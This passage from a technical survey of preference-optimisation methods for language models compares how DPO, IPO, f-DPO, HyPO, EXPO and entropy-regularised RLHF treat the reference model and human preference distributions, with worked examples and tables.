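*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce many more members of the family. Training a reward model is a classification problem, in which the difference between two scores predicts which response won. Statisticians have devised many losses f for such problems. Replacing the score difference with λu, where μ is the logarithm, turns each of them into a preference loss f(λu). The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − λu), gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The hinge loss is not differentiable at λu = 1, but this does not affect the results below.

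The original SLiC is not in the family because its loss has no reference probabilities. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the hinge loss to log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). A separate term keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model by raising the probability of a target text, taken from the demonstrations or from the best of the model's own samples. Tang and colleagues leave this term out.

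SimPO is outside the family because it drops the reference model. It also divides each log-probability by the response's length and sets a fixed margin by which the winner should lead. Without those two additions, and with raters who sometimes disagree, its optimum would be proportional to (π*)^(1/λ). That equals π* at λ = 1, but approaches a uniform policy rather than the reference as λ grows. KTO is also outside the family because it trains on single responses marked good or bad, so its data need not include pairs.

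### How λ moves the optimum

Suppose a share p of raters prefer y₁ out of two responses to a prompt. If u is the value when y₁ wins, the average of a loss of the type Tang and colleagues study is p f(λu) + (1 − p) f(−λu). Because λ and u appear only as a product, the value of λu that minimizes this average depends only on p for a given f. The table gives this value, written v, for six classification losses that they list.

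| f(v) | Preference method | Best λu, p = 2/3 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + e^(−v)) | DPO | 0.69 | 2.20 | infinite |
| (v − 1)² | IPO | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1 |
| max(0, 1 − v) | SLiC, rewritten | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| max(0, 1 − v)² | new | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1 or more |
| e^(−v) | new | 0.35 | 1.10 | infinite |
| 1/(1 + e^v)² | new | 0.69 | 2.20 | infinite |

(In the squared loss written this way, λ is twice the λ of the IPO loss above.)

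The hinge loss gives the same result for a two-thirds majority as for a 90% majority, so the only preference information the rewritten SLiC uses is which response is more popular. The exponential loss at a given λ has the same optimum as DPO at twice that λ.

Tang and colleagues require f to be decreasing at zero. The average loss has slope (2p − 1)λf′(0) at u = 0, which is therefore negative when y₁ has a majority, so the best λu is positive. Dividing this value by λ gives the best u, which shrinks to zero as λ rises, returning the policy to the reference, and grows without limit as λ falls, leaving only y₁. So on this prompt, every loss in the table has the limits of the weak criterion whenever raters disagree but a majority prefers one response.

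In their language-model experiments, several of these losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, although the best λ differed by loss. This roughly fits the table, where much of the difference between rows is in scale.

### Why no member reaches π*

Hu and colleagues' printed proof takes μ to be the logarithm. Write B(λ) for the best value of u on a pair. Rearranging the definition of u gives

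π(y₁)/π(y₂) = e^(B(λ)) · π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

If B(λ) approaches a finite limit as λ falls, the policy's odds still depend on the reference's odds. If B(λ) goes to infinity, one of the two responses gets all the probability. Neither case meets the strong criterion, which requires the policy to approach π* from any reference. A finite limit could happen to give the right odds for one reference, but it would then give the wrong odds for others.

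The theorem covers every increasing μ, but that formula holds only for the logarithm. This gap matters because f-DPO uses other functions, but a small example can close it.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer y₁, so that π* = (2/3, 1/3). If the reference is also (2/3, 1/3), reaching π* means not moving, and u must be 0. If the reference is (1/2, 1/2), the probability ratios at π* are 4/3 and 2/3, so u must equal μ(4/3) − μ(2/3). This is positive whenever μ is strictly increasing. But the average loss,

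(2/3) ψ(u, λ) + (1/3) ψ(−u, λ),

is the same function of u in both cases. Both of the required values are attainable from either reference, so if the loss has a single best policy, the best u cannot approach zero from one reference and a positive number from the other. From at least one of them, the policy misses π*.

The other half of the printed argument, that an infinite u leaves a single response, carries over to f-DPO because, as with single labels, u becomes infinite only when the loser's probability goes to zero. For some other choices of μ, u is always finite. The chi-squared divergence, for example, gives μ(t) = 2(t − 1), so u cannot exceed 4 when the reference gives both responses equal probability. With DPO's ψ and a two-thirds majority, the optimal u reaches 4 at λ ≈ 0.17, and at any lower λ the policy always gives y₁. With the logarithm, a finite u means that the policy's odds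 depend on the reference's. This isn't true for every μ, but the theorem's conclusion still holds.

### Changing the divergence

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPO partly because RLHF with a reverse KL penalty tends to make a model's responses less varied. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, meet the method's conditions on f′, but total variation and chi-squared do not. When f′ is finite at zero, the optimum may give some responses exactly zero probability, and an extra term for those responses then doesn't cancel between winner and loser. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes chi-squared as a more aggressive regulariser than KL that reduces over-optimisation, but the example above shows that the theorem still applies to it.

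Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the RLHF side. With an f-divergence penalty, a response that keeps some probability has

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹[(r(y) − c)/λ],

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference still multiplies everything. They add that other divergences introduce a bias even where KL has none, at λ = 1 with a uniform reference. Their printed formula omits c, which drops out of the ratios only for KL, but solving the two-response case directly supports them. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁ and λ is 1. The table gives the probability of y₁ at the optimum.

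| Penalty | Reference gives y₁ 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| Forward KL | 27% | 68% | 94% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 50% | 82% | 97% |

Only reverse KL with an even reference gives 70%.

Xiao and colleagues also say that preference collapse persists under any f-divergence. This is true when the reference gives a response zero probability. When the probability is very small but not zero, the missing constant matters. If the reference gives y₁ 1% and λ is 0.5, the optimum gives y₁ about 5% under reverse KL but about 42% under forward KL. The forward KL derivative, −1/t, levels off as the ratio t grows, so greatly increasing a rare response's probability adds little penalty. Changing the divergence therefore can't remove the bias, but it can greatly weaken it where it is most severe.

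### Why good prompts move too

The two references in the proof can also represent a good prompt, where the reference model is already correct, and a bad prompt, where it isn't. DPO at λ = 1 doubles the odds of y₁ on both. This raises the probability of y₁ from 50% to the correct 67% on the bad prompt, but from the correct 67% to 80% on the good prompt.

Hu and colleagues' preservation theorem generalises this. It assumes that the comparisons for each prompt involve only one pair of responses, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that raters sometimes disagree. It also assumes that at least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability. The average loss is the same function of u on those two prompts, so the same u minimises it on both. If that u is zero, the policy does not improve on the bad prompt, and if it is not zero, the policy moves away from π* on the good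 prompt.

In a large dataset, some good and bad prompts are likely to have nearly equal preference probabilities. The assumption that they are equal isn't needed for DPO, IPO, f-DPO and the rewritten SLiC, because the slope of ψ at u = 0 is nonzero for these losses. The slope of the average loss there is (2p − 1) times the slope of ψ, so u moves away from 0 on any good prompt where a majority prefers one response, whatever the other prompts are like.

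The assumption rules out some unusual losses whose ψ is flat at zero. Suppose ψ rises three times as fast to the left of zero as it falls to the right. The loss's optimum would stay at the reference for majorities below 75% and move for larger ones. Such a loss could preserve a good prompt with a 60 to 40 split and improve a bad prompt with a 90 to 10 split, but it would leave every bad prompt with a 60 to 40 split uncorrected.

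The restriction to one pair is easy to lift for DPO. When π_ref equals π*, the optimum is proportional to (π*)^(1 + 1/λ). At λ = 1, this means squaring each probability and rescaling, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into the (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) found earlier.

### The two-prompt experiment

Hu and colleagues tested preservation with the good and bad prompts described earlier. They sampled the two prompts equally often and gave the policy one free number for each of the three responses to each prompt. They then trained it to convergence over a range of λ with DPO, IPO, f-DPO (using the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and their own loss, EXPO. As λ fell, the policies trained with the three existing methods moved further from π* on the good prompt. Only EXPO preserved the good prompt while improving the bad one.

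The bad prompt, with π* = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and a reference of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), is harder than the theorem requires. DPO's exact optimum there is

π_λ ∝ (0.6 · 2^(1/λ), 0.2, 0.2 · 2^(1/λ)).

At λ = 1 this is about (0.67, 0.11, 0.22). Its total variation distance from π* is 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the reference, so DPO makes the policy worse. No other λ helps, because the distance rises steadily toward 0.35 as λ falls.

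The reference model's only error is the ratio between the two tied responses, which DPO never changes. DPO lowers the second response's probability, which was already correct. IPO and f-DPO also keep tied responses in their original ratio, so their optima follow the same path as DPO's, but at different values of λ. None of the three could have improved on the reference model for this prompt at any setting.

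The shared example, with π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), illustrates the trade-off better because DPO can improve it. The table gives DPO's distance from π* on all three prompts.

| λ | Good prompt | Bad prompt with a tie | Shared example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
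| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If half of a developer's prompts were like the good prompt and half like the shared example, the average distance would start at 0.10. The best λ, slightly below 2, would reduce it only to about 0.09.

### Pairs the reference ranks wrongly

A prompt can also be bad because the reference model prefers the losing response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call such comparisons *pessimistic pairs*. They argue that DPO's training signal on these pairs weakens too early, a failure they call *premature satisfaction*.

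The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to σ(−u′), where u′ is λ times how far training has raised the winner's log-odds above the reference's. If λ is 1 and training has raised the winner's log-odds from −3 to −1, the policy still produces the loser 2.7 times as often as the winner. But because the log-odds have risen by 2, σ(−u′) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. In a loss without a reference, the factor would still be 0.73.

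With a single label, this only slows training, since the factor never reaches zero. When raters disagree, the optimum itself can put the two responses in the wrong order, as in the earlier examples where the reference contradicts the preferences. If two thirds of raters prefer the winner and the reference log-odds are −3, the order is right only when λ is below about 0.23.

Yuan and colleagues used three reference models based on Llama-3-8B to measure how common these pairs are in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 training examples. Stronger references ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even one already tuned with SimPO got about 45% wrong. Some of these errors are probably due to length rather than quality, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities.

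The proposed remedy, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on pessimistic pairs, where the reference favours the loser. DPO subtracts the reference's log-odds for the winner, whereas HyPO subtracts the larger of those log-odds and zero. HyPO's loss therefore no longer depends on u alone, which puts it outside the quasi-convex family and lets it reduce some errors that DPO cannot. For example, with two responses, evenly split raters and a reference that favours one response by three to one, DPO stays at three to one at every λ, while HyPO's optimum is about 1.7 to one.

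HyPO still meets neither interpolation criterion. When most raters disagree with the reference about two responses, its optimum at very high λ splits probability evenly between them instead of matching the reference. It also does not preserve good prompts. On the two-response good prompt at λ = 1, HyPO raises y₁ from 67% to 76%, while DPO raises it to 80%.

On Llama-3-8B, with the same reference and training settings, the model gave the winner the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs when trained with HyPO and 55.9% when trained with DPO. This measures whether the order is right, not whether the proportions match human preferences. HyPO also beat DPO on every instruction-following benchmark that Yuan and colleagues report, but those runs added a stronger reference and a fixed margin of 10. Removing both additions lowered HyPO's average across four Llama-3 scores by 4.2 points, out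 of a total lead over DPO of 8.9, so the change to the reference term accounts for roughly half of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also warn that when the reference is right and the label is wrong, HyPO trains harder on the wrong label than DPO does.

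## EXPO: losses designed to reach the preference distribution

A quasi-convex loss measures the policy against the reference inside every comparison, so the reference's errors carry over into the result. Hu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the policy directly with human preferences and bringing in the reference separately. Their approach, EXPO (explicit preference optimisation), has two losses. The compositional loss, which they proposed in 2024 as TYPO ("tame your preference optimization"), adds a preference term to a reference term. The regression loss fits the policy to an average of the reference's pairwise probabilities and the human ones.

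### The compositional loss

Write P_π(y₁ ≻ y₂) = π(y₁)/[π(y₁) + π(y₂)] for the policy's own pairwise probability. The compositional loss is

average of log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)) over the comparisons + λ KL(π_ref‖π).

The first term equals −log P_π(y_w ≻ y_l), the loss for training a Bradley–Terry reward model with log π(y) as the score. It is also DPO's loss at λ = 1 with a uniform reference, where DPO's optimum is exactly π*.

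This term needs only labels. Take a pair in which a share p of raters prefer y₁, and let t be the policy's probability for y₁ in that pair. Averaged over many labels, the term is

−p log t − (1 − p) log(1 − t),

which equals the KL divergence of the policy's split from the raters' split, plus a number that depends only on p. Training on labels therefore minimises the distance from p* even though nobody computes p*.

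Apart from a constant, the second term is the average of −log π(y) over responses from the reference model, so minimising it fine-tunes the policy on the reference model's own output. A developer can generate those responses before training, from unlabelled prompts, whereas the RLHF penalty needs new samples from the policy as it changes. But the responses must represent the reference distribution faithfully. In their 2024 language-model test, Hu and colleagues drew one response per prompt, restricted each token to the most likely candidates and penalised repetition. With those settings, the second term pulls the policy towards a narrower distribution than π_ref.

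If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons link all the responses, the first term is minimized only at π*. The second term is minimized only at π_ref. The optimum therefore tends to π* as λ falls to zero and to π_ref as λ grows, which are the two limits in the strong criterion. Between these limits, lowering λ never increases the first term at the optimum or reduces the second. If it did, swapping the optima for the two values of λ would lower the loss at one of those values. This property gives a definite meaning to the third condition, which Hu and colleagues leave undefined.

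EXPO also preserves π_ref on good prompts, where π_ref equals π*. The same policy minimises both terms of the loss, so it also minimises their weighted sum at every λ. This is why only EXPO kept the good prompt unchanged in the two-prompt experiment.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024), released shortly before TYPO, had already combined the same preference term with a reverse KL penalty. It proves that, under the Bradley–Terry model and with every pair in the data, π* is the term's only stationary point, so training a fully flexible policy cannot get stuck anywhere else. It also adds an exponent, α, which moves the minimum to a policy proportional to exp(r*(y)/α). In the shared example, an α of 0.5 gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and an α of 2 gives (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). This lets a developer choose how concentrated the policy should be separately from how close it stays to the reference. *Fusing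 Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar uniqueness result for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, again assuming Bradley–Terry preferences.

### Averaging probabilities instead of adding log-odds

With two responses, the compositional loss has a simple optimum. Let p be the share of people who prefer y₁ and q the reference's probability of y₁. Since π(y₁) and π(y₂) add up to one, the loss is, up to a constant,

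−(p + λq) log π(y₁) − [(1 − p) + λ(1 − q)] log π(y₂),

and its minimum is at

π(y₁) = (p + λq)/(1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the two probabilities, and the weights add up to one. DPO instead adds 1/λ times the human log-odds to the reference's log-odds. The table gives the probability of y₁ when 70% of people prefer it.

| λ | EXPO, reference 10% | DPO, reference 10% | EXPO, reference 90% | DPO, reference 90% |
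|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 11% | 88% | 91% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 99.8% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 69% | about 100% | 70% | about 100% |

DPO can't correct a reference that exaggerates the majority view, but EXPO lowers 90% towards 70%.

The difference is larger when the reference is extremely lopsided, as Xiao and colleagues found it often is. Suppose the reference produces y₁ one time in a million and 70% of people prefer it. At λ = 1, the compositional optimum produces y₁ 35% of the time, while DPO's optimum produces it about two times in a million. The direction of the KL term also matters. With the reverse KL penalty of *Soft Preference Optimization*, at the same weight and with α = 1, the optimum produces y₁ about 6% of the time. These are all exact optima, and a short training run starting from the reference could end far from any of them.

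### The interpolation experiment

The shared example comes from an interpolation experiment that Hu and colleagues adapted from Azar and colleagues' bandit experiments. They trained on comparisons of all three pairs in batches of 20. The learning rate was 0.001 for DPO, IPO and f-DPO (with the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and 0.0005 for EXPO. The plotted EXPO results use the compositional loss, and Hu and colleagues report that the regression loss converges similarly.

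At λ = 0.00001, f-DPO converged to always giving response a, as DPO and IPO did, while EXPO converged close to π*. As λ increased from there to 100, only EXPO moved smoothly from π* to the reference model.

No independent replication appears to have been published, but the problem is small enough to check by calculation. At the compositional optimum, each response satisfies

(1/3) Σ [P_π(y ≻ y′) − p*(y ≻ y′)] + λ [π(y) − π_ref(y)] = 0,

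where the sum runs over the other two responses and the factor of one third reflects equally common pairs. Solving these equations gives the following path.

| λ | Optimal policy (a, b, c) | Distance to π_ref | Distance to π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.38, 0.15) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | (0.57, 0.32, 0.11) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.004 |

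The calculation agrees with the experiment. The distance to π* falls steadily, whereas the corresponding distance for DPO falls and then rises. With three responses, the optimum is no longer an exact average of the two policies. At λ = 1 it is (0.47, 0.38, 0.15), while equal weights would give (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). The low-λ limit doesn't depend on the reference model. Even with the contradictory reference (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the optimum at λ = 0.01 is about (0.59, 0.30, 0.11).

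### The regression loss

The regression loss makes the averaging explicit. For λ between 0 and 1, it is the average over comparisons of

( P_π(y_w ≻ y_l) − [λ P_ref(y_w ≻ y_l) + (1 − λ) p*(y_w ≻ y_l)] )²,

where P_ref is the reference's pairwise probability. In this form the loss contains p*, which is unknown. Hu and colleagues prove that replacing p* with 1, the label of the observed winner, doesn't change the optimum.

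To see why, write r for the reference's probability of y₁ in a pair, and p and t as before. When y₁ wins, the loss becomes (t − λr − (1 − λ))². When y₂ wins, both the policy's probability and the target refer to y₂, and the expression simplifies to (t − λr)². Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives

(t − λr − (1 − λ)p)² + (1 − λ)² p(1 − p).

The last part doesn't involve the policy, so the best t is the average λr + (1 − λ)p. For example, if p is 0.7, r is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the target for t is 0.55 when y₁ wins and 0.05 when y₂ wins. Weighted 70 to 30, these targets average 0.40, which is the intended value.

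At λ = 0 the targets are the human preference probabilities, and at λ = 1 they are the reference model's probabilities, so the loss has both limits of the strong criterion. If the reference model already matches human preferences on a prompt, averaging the two leaves the target unchanged, so the loss also preserves the model's behavior on that prompt. With two responses, the loss has the same optimum at λ = 0.5 as the compositional loss has at λ = 1.

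#### Targets that no policy can match

With three or more responses, the averaged targets are usually inconsistent. In the shared example at λ = 0.5, the target odds of 1.4 for a over b and 2.43 for b over c imply odds of 1.4 × 2.43 = 3.4 for a over c, but the target is 3.2. Wills and colleagues show that the same consistency condition applies to any method that represents preferences as differences in scores.

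The mismatch is harmless here. When all pairs are equally common, the optimum is about (0.493, 0.357, 0.150), which puts every pairwise probability within half a percentage point of its target.

A lopsided reference makes the targets more inconsistent with each other. Suppose π* is unchanged but the reference makes b vastly more likely than a, and a vastly more likely than c. At λ = 0.5, the target odds are then about 0.5 for a over b, 7 for b over c and 13 for a over c. The first two multiply to only 3.5, so no single policy can meet all three targets, and the best compromise misses them by about 2, 6 and 4 percentage points. This problem doesn't arise at λ = 0 or λ = 1, where each set of targets comes from a single policy.

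Lopsided pairs also slow training. The gradient of the regression loss with respect to the policy's log-odds includes the factor t(1 − t), which is 0.25 at an even split but 0.001 when the winner has a thousandth of the pair's probability. A policy that starts from such a reference barely moves at first, even if people strongly prefer the winner. The compositional loss has no such factor. The regression loss avoids IPO's very large targets at low λ, but its gradient is very weak on the pairs the reference gets most wrong.

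#### Averaging log-odds instead

Averaging log-odds avoids the consistency problem, because an average of score differences is itself a score difference. Hu and colleagues consider a squared loss on these averages but reject it because it can't be trained from labels. A single label has infinite log-odds, and the average of log-odds is not the log-odds of the average.

A logistic loss gets around this obstacle. For 0 ≤ λ < 1, consider

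−log σ( [log (π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − λ log (π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))] / (1 − λ) ).

By the argument used for DPO, the expression inside σ equals the human log-odds at the optimum whenever raters sometimes disagree. The policy's log-odds are then λ times the reference's plus 1 − λ times the human ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single policy satisfies this for every pair:

π_λ ∝ (π_ref)^λ · (π*)^(1 − λ).

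In the shared example at λ = 0.5, it is about (0.501, 0.354, 0.145). The loss has both limits of the strong criterion, preserves good prompts and needs only labels. It looks almost like DPO, but it gives the reference's log-odds less weight than the policy's, which takes it outside the quasi-convex family. Like DPO, it has no finite optimum when a prompt's only pair carries a single label, a problem both EXPO losses avoid at any positive λ.

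### One label per pair

Hu and colleagues criticise DPO for ignoring the reference when each pair has one label. EXPO still uses the reference on such data, but its guarantee of reaching π* fails there too. With two responses and a measured preference of 1, the winner's optimal probability is (1 + λq)/(1 + λ) under the compositional loss and λq + 1 − λ under the regression loss. Both depend on the reference at every positive λ, but as λ vanishes both tend to 1 rather than 0.7, even if only 70% of people would have chosen the winner.

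In the shared example, suppose one rater compares each pair and the labels are a over b, b over c and a over c. At λ = 0.01 the compositional optimum is about (0.98, 0.02, 0.0001). With the true shares instead of these labels, it would be (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). So on this dataset EXPO, like IPO, has the limits of the weak criterion.

The problem can arise well before λ reaches zero. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.05 for the compositional loss and 0.2 for the regression loss in their language-model tests on Anthropic's data. At these values, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the pair has only one label, the exact optimum gives the winner 98% under the compositional loss and 90% under the regression loss.

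These figures describe a policy that fits the dataset perfectly, which takes many passes through the data. On a first pass, each new label gives a gradient that is correct on average for the whole population of raters. A single pass over a large dataset could therefore move the policy towards π*, particularly if the network pools labels from similar prompts. DPO benefits from this too, so it isn't an advantage specific to EXPO.

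### Which pairs people compare

Recovering π* doesn't require comparing every pair. In the shared example, accurate shares for a against b and b against c are enough, because the Bradley–Terry model then determines the share for a against c. But if people compare only a with b, the labels don't determine the probability of c.

The two EXPO losses handle this differently. In the compositional loss, raising the logit (the number that goes into the softmax) of a response nobody compared changes the loss at the rate λ[π(y) − π_ref(y)]. This rate is zero at the optimum, so the response keeps its reference probability at every positive λ. If only a and b are compared, the policy approaches (0.53, 0.27, 0.20) as λ falls toward zero. The ratio of a to b is correct, but c stays at 0.20 instead of falling to 0.10. The loss therefore fails the strong criterion, but this is probably useful in practice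 because it keeps gibberish as rare as it was under the reference.

The regression loss has no separate reference term, so it leaves the probability of c completely undetermined, as IPO does.

With finite data, the preference term alone may have no minimum even if the comparisons connect all the responses, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Hu and colleagues cite that paper for the uniqueness of the scores. There is no minimum when one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, which also leaves DPO without an optimum. A minimum exists exactly when every group smaller than the full set has lost at least once to a response outside it, a condition that *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) traces to a 1957 paper by Ford.

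### When the Bradley–Terry model fails

If no scores fit the preferences, π* doesn't exist, but the compositional loss still has a low-λ limit as long as raters sometimes disagree about each pair. The limit is the policy whose scores come closest to fitting the data. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by equal majorities, and the pairs are equally common, this policy gives each response a third of the probability, whereas DPO stays at the reference.

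Outside such symmetrical cases, the limit depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the earlier electorate, 55% prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c and 95% prefer b to c. If all pairs are equally common, the limit under the compositional loss is (0.34, 0.52, 0.14), so b is the most likely response even though majorities prefer a to both b and c. If people compare a with b twelve times as often as either other pair, the limit is (0.46, 0.40, 0.14) and a is the most likely. IPO is also sensitive to the mix of comparisons, but it switches from always giving one response to always giving another, while EXPO only changes the proportions.

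*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes what Bradley–Terry training learns under a different assumption, that winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions. The fitted score is then the log of the ratio of the winner distribution to the loser distribution. For EXPO's preference term, this means a response's probability depends on how overrepresented it is among winners, not on how often it occurs. A string that makes up a millionth of the winners and a millionth of the losers would get the same probability as one that makes up a tenth of each. Because there are a vast number of rare strings, the reference term has to keep their probabilities low.

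### Shared parameters and later work

Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping and weight decay don't undermine EXPO's derivation, because it never relied on an unconstrained solution to the RLHF problem. This is an advantage over DPO, whose original derivation is somewhat weaker under such constraints, as Kong and colleagues argue. But EXPO's guarantees still concern an unconstrained optimum.

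Suppose a model must give the first response the same probability on two equally common prompts. The reference model gives it 60% on both. People prefer it 60% of the time on the first prompt, where the reference already matches their preferences, and 80% of the time on the second. At λ = 1, the optimum of EXPO's compositional loss is 65% on both prompts, which improves the second but doesn't preserve the match on the first. DPO moves both to 78%, which does more damage to the first prompt.

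In *From Implicit Rewards to Explicit Objectives for Human Preference Alignment*, a course report from the University of North Carolina, Kim, Sakanaveeti and Dimou argue that training can improve bad prompts without any trade-off because the gradient on good prompts is zero at π*. This is correct if each prompt has its own parameters, as in the synthetic tests, but a language model shares its parameters across prompts. They don't rerun the experiments. They caution that the synthetic problems are deliberately simple, that the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, and that the language-model tests use only offline data and rely on GPT-4 as the judge.

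Among other methods, *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong et al., 2025) replaces the preference model and reports better results than DPO on open benchmarks. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) keeps a KL-penalised reward but replaces the reference with the *winning policy*, the distribution that the preferred responses come from. In the shared example, if the reference generates both responses in each pair, the winning policy is about (0.51, 0.39, 0.10), less than half as far from π* as the reference is. But with a KL penalty around any fixed policy, the trained policy still concentrates on a single response as λ falls if one response has the highest reward, so IRPO's objective doesn't meet the strong criterion.

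## Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term

EXPO reaches π* by giving up reward maximisation. Xiao and colleagues keep it in their method, preference-matching RLHF, and change only the penalty. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π(y). Entropy is zero when the policy always gives one response and highest when it gives every response equally often. The bonus needs a weight of exactly 1 to reach π*, and the objective contains no reference model.

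### Deriving the regulariser

Suppose that for a given prompt training maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))],

where R is some unknown function of a response's own probability. The aim is to find every R that makes π* the optimum, whatever the rewards are. Because the probabilities sum to one, the slope of the objective with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant m at the optimum:

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) R′(π(y)) = m.

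If the rewards are the true scores, r(y) equals log π*(y) plus a constant. Setting π equal to π* then gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + c,

where c is the same for every response. With three or more responses, any two probabilities that add up to less than one can occur together in some π*. An R that works for all rewards must therefore satisfy this equation at every π between 0 and 1. Differentiating removes c and leaves what Xiao and colleagues call the preference-matching differential equation:

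π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR(π), so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects training. C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of responses. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy.

The derivation rules out every other form of R. To check that this one works, substitute r(y) = log π*(y) + log Z into the objective:

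Σ π(y) [r(y) − log π(y)] = log Z − KL(π‖π*).

The KL divergence is zero only at π*, so π* is the only optimum. In the shared example, where log Z is log 10, the objective is 2.30 at π*, 2.21 at the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and 1.79 for a policy that always gives *a*.

Xiao and colleagues also let R differ between responses, in which case C₂ may vary with the response but C₁ must stay constant. At λ = 1 the KL penalty contributes −log π(y) + log π_ref(y), so log π_ref(y) takes the place of C₁. That term is constant only when the reference is uniform, so the KL penalty biases the result for any other reference.

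A further theorem extends the result by replacing the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model with another increasing function g, so that the odds between two responses are g(r(y₁))/g(r(y₂)). The theorem appears to be wrong for most choices of g. Its proof treats the sum of g over all responses as if it only added a constant to each reward, which is true when g is exponential but not in general. For example, if g(r) = r and two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the policy that matches these odds gives the first response two thirds of the time. But the theorem's regulariser works out as −π/2, and the optimal policy under it always gives the first response.

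### Why the weight must be 1

Entropy bonuses are much older than preference tuning. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning uses one with an adjustable weight, α, and its optimum is

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α) ∝ π*(y)^(1/α).

Only α = 1 gives π*. The policy approaches the mode policy as α falls to zero and a uniform policy as α grows.

A weight of 1 is correct only if the rewards are in the Bradley–Terry model's units, where a difference of log 2 means odds of two to one. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the target, but rescaling the rewards does. Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as free of tuning, yet in their experiments they divide the learned reward by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They argue that learned rewards are often inaccurate and that rescaling may make them more accurate. If the reward model were accurate, dividing by 0.1 would exaggerate majority preferences as much as a KL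 penalty does at λ = 0.1.

### The cost of dropping the reference

Without a reference model, only the rewards keep gibberish rare. OPT-1.3B's vocabulary allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If one sensible response scores g higher than each of the others, the odds of gibberish against that response under π* are 10⁴⁷e^(−g). Keeping gibberish below 1% then requires g to be at least 113, a gap at which people would choose a given gibberish string over the sensible response about once in 10⁴⁹ comparisons. No set of human comparisons could establish a gap this large, and each extra token raises the required gap by another 10.8.

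Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalise badly to meaningless text. But the calculation also applies to the true scores, so even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. If people picked each gibberish string over the sensible response once in a million comparisons, a policy that exactly matched the preference rate for every pair would almost always produce gibberish.

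The experiments measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response. A model that gave 2,000 tokens equal probability at every step would have a perplexity of 2,000. OPT-1.3B reached about 2,344 with the entropy bonus, against about 7 with a KL penalty. Llama-2-7B showed a much smaller gap, with 7.15 for the entropy bonus and 5.48 for the KL penalty, but some of its output was still unusable, including a long run of the word "thank". Perplexity can miss this failure because a repeated word is easy to predict. The entropy bonus does not favour repetition, so that example probably reflects faulty rewards or unstable training.

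Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared entropy bonuses with KL penalties on a summarisation task, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They divided the entropy bonus by response length because longer responses have lower probabilities and would otherwise receive a larger one. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where KL-penalised training works well, all three models over-optimised the reward whatever the entropy weight. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting point, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at lower rates.

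Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus raises the effective reward of any output the policy makes less likely. Each setting had only one run. Dividing by length also means the optimum is not π*, so these experiments test a variant of preference-matching RLHF rather than the method itself.

### The conditional variant

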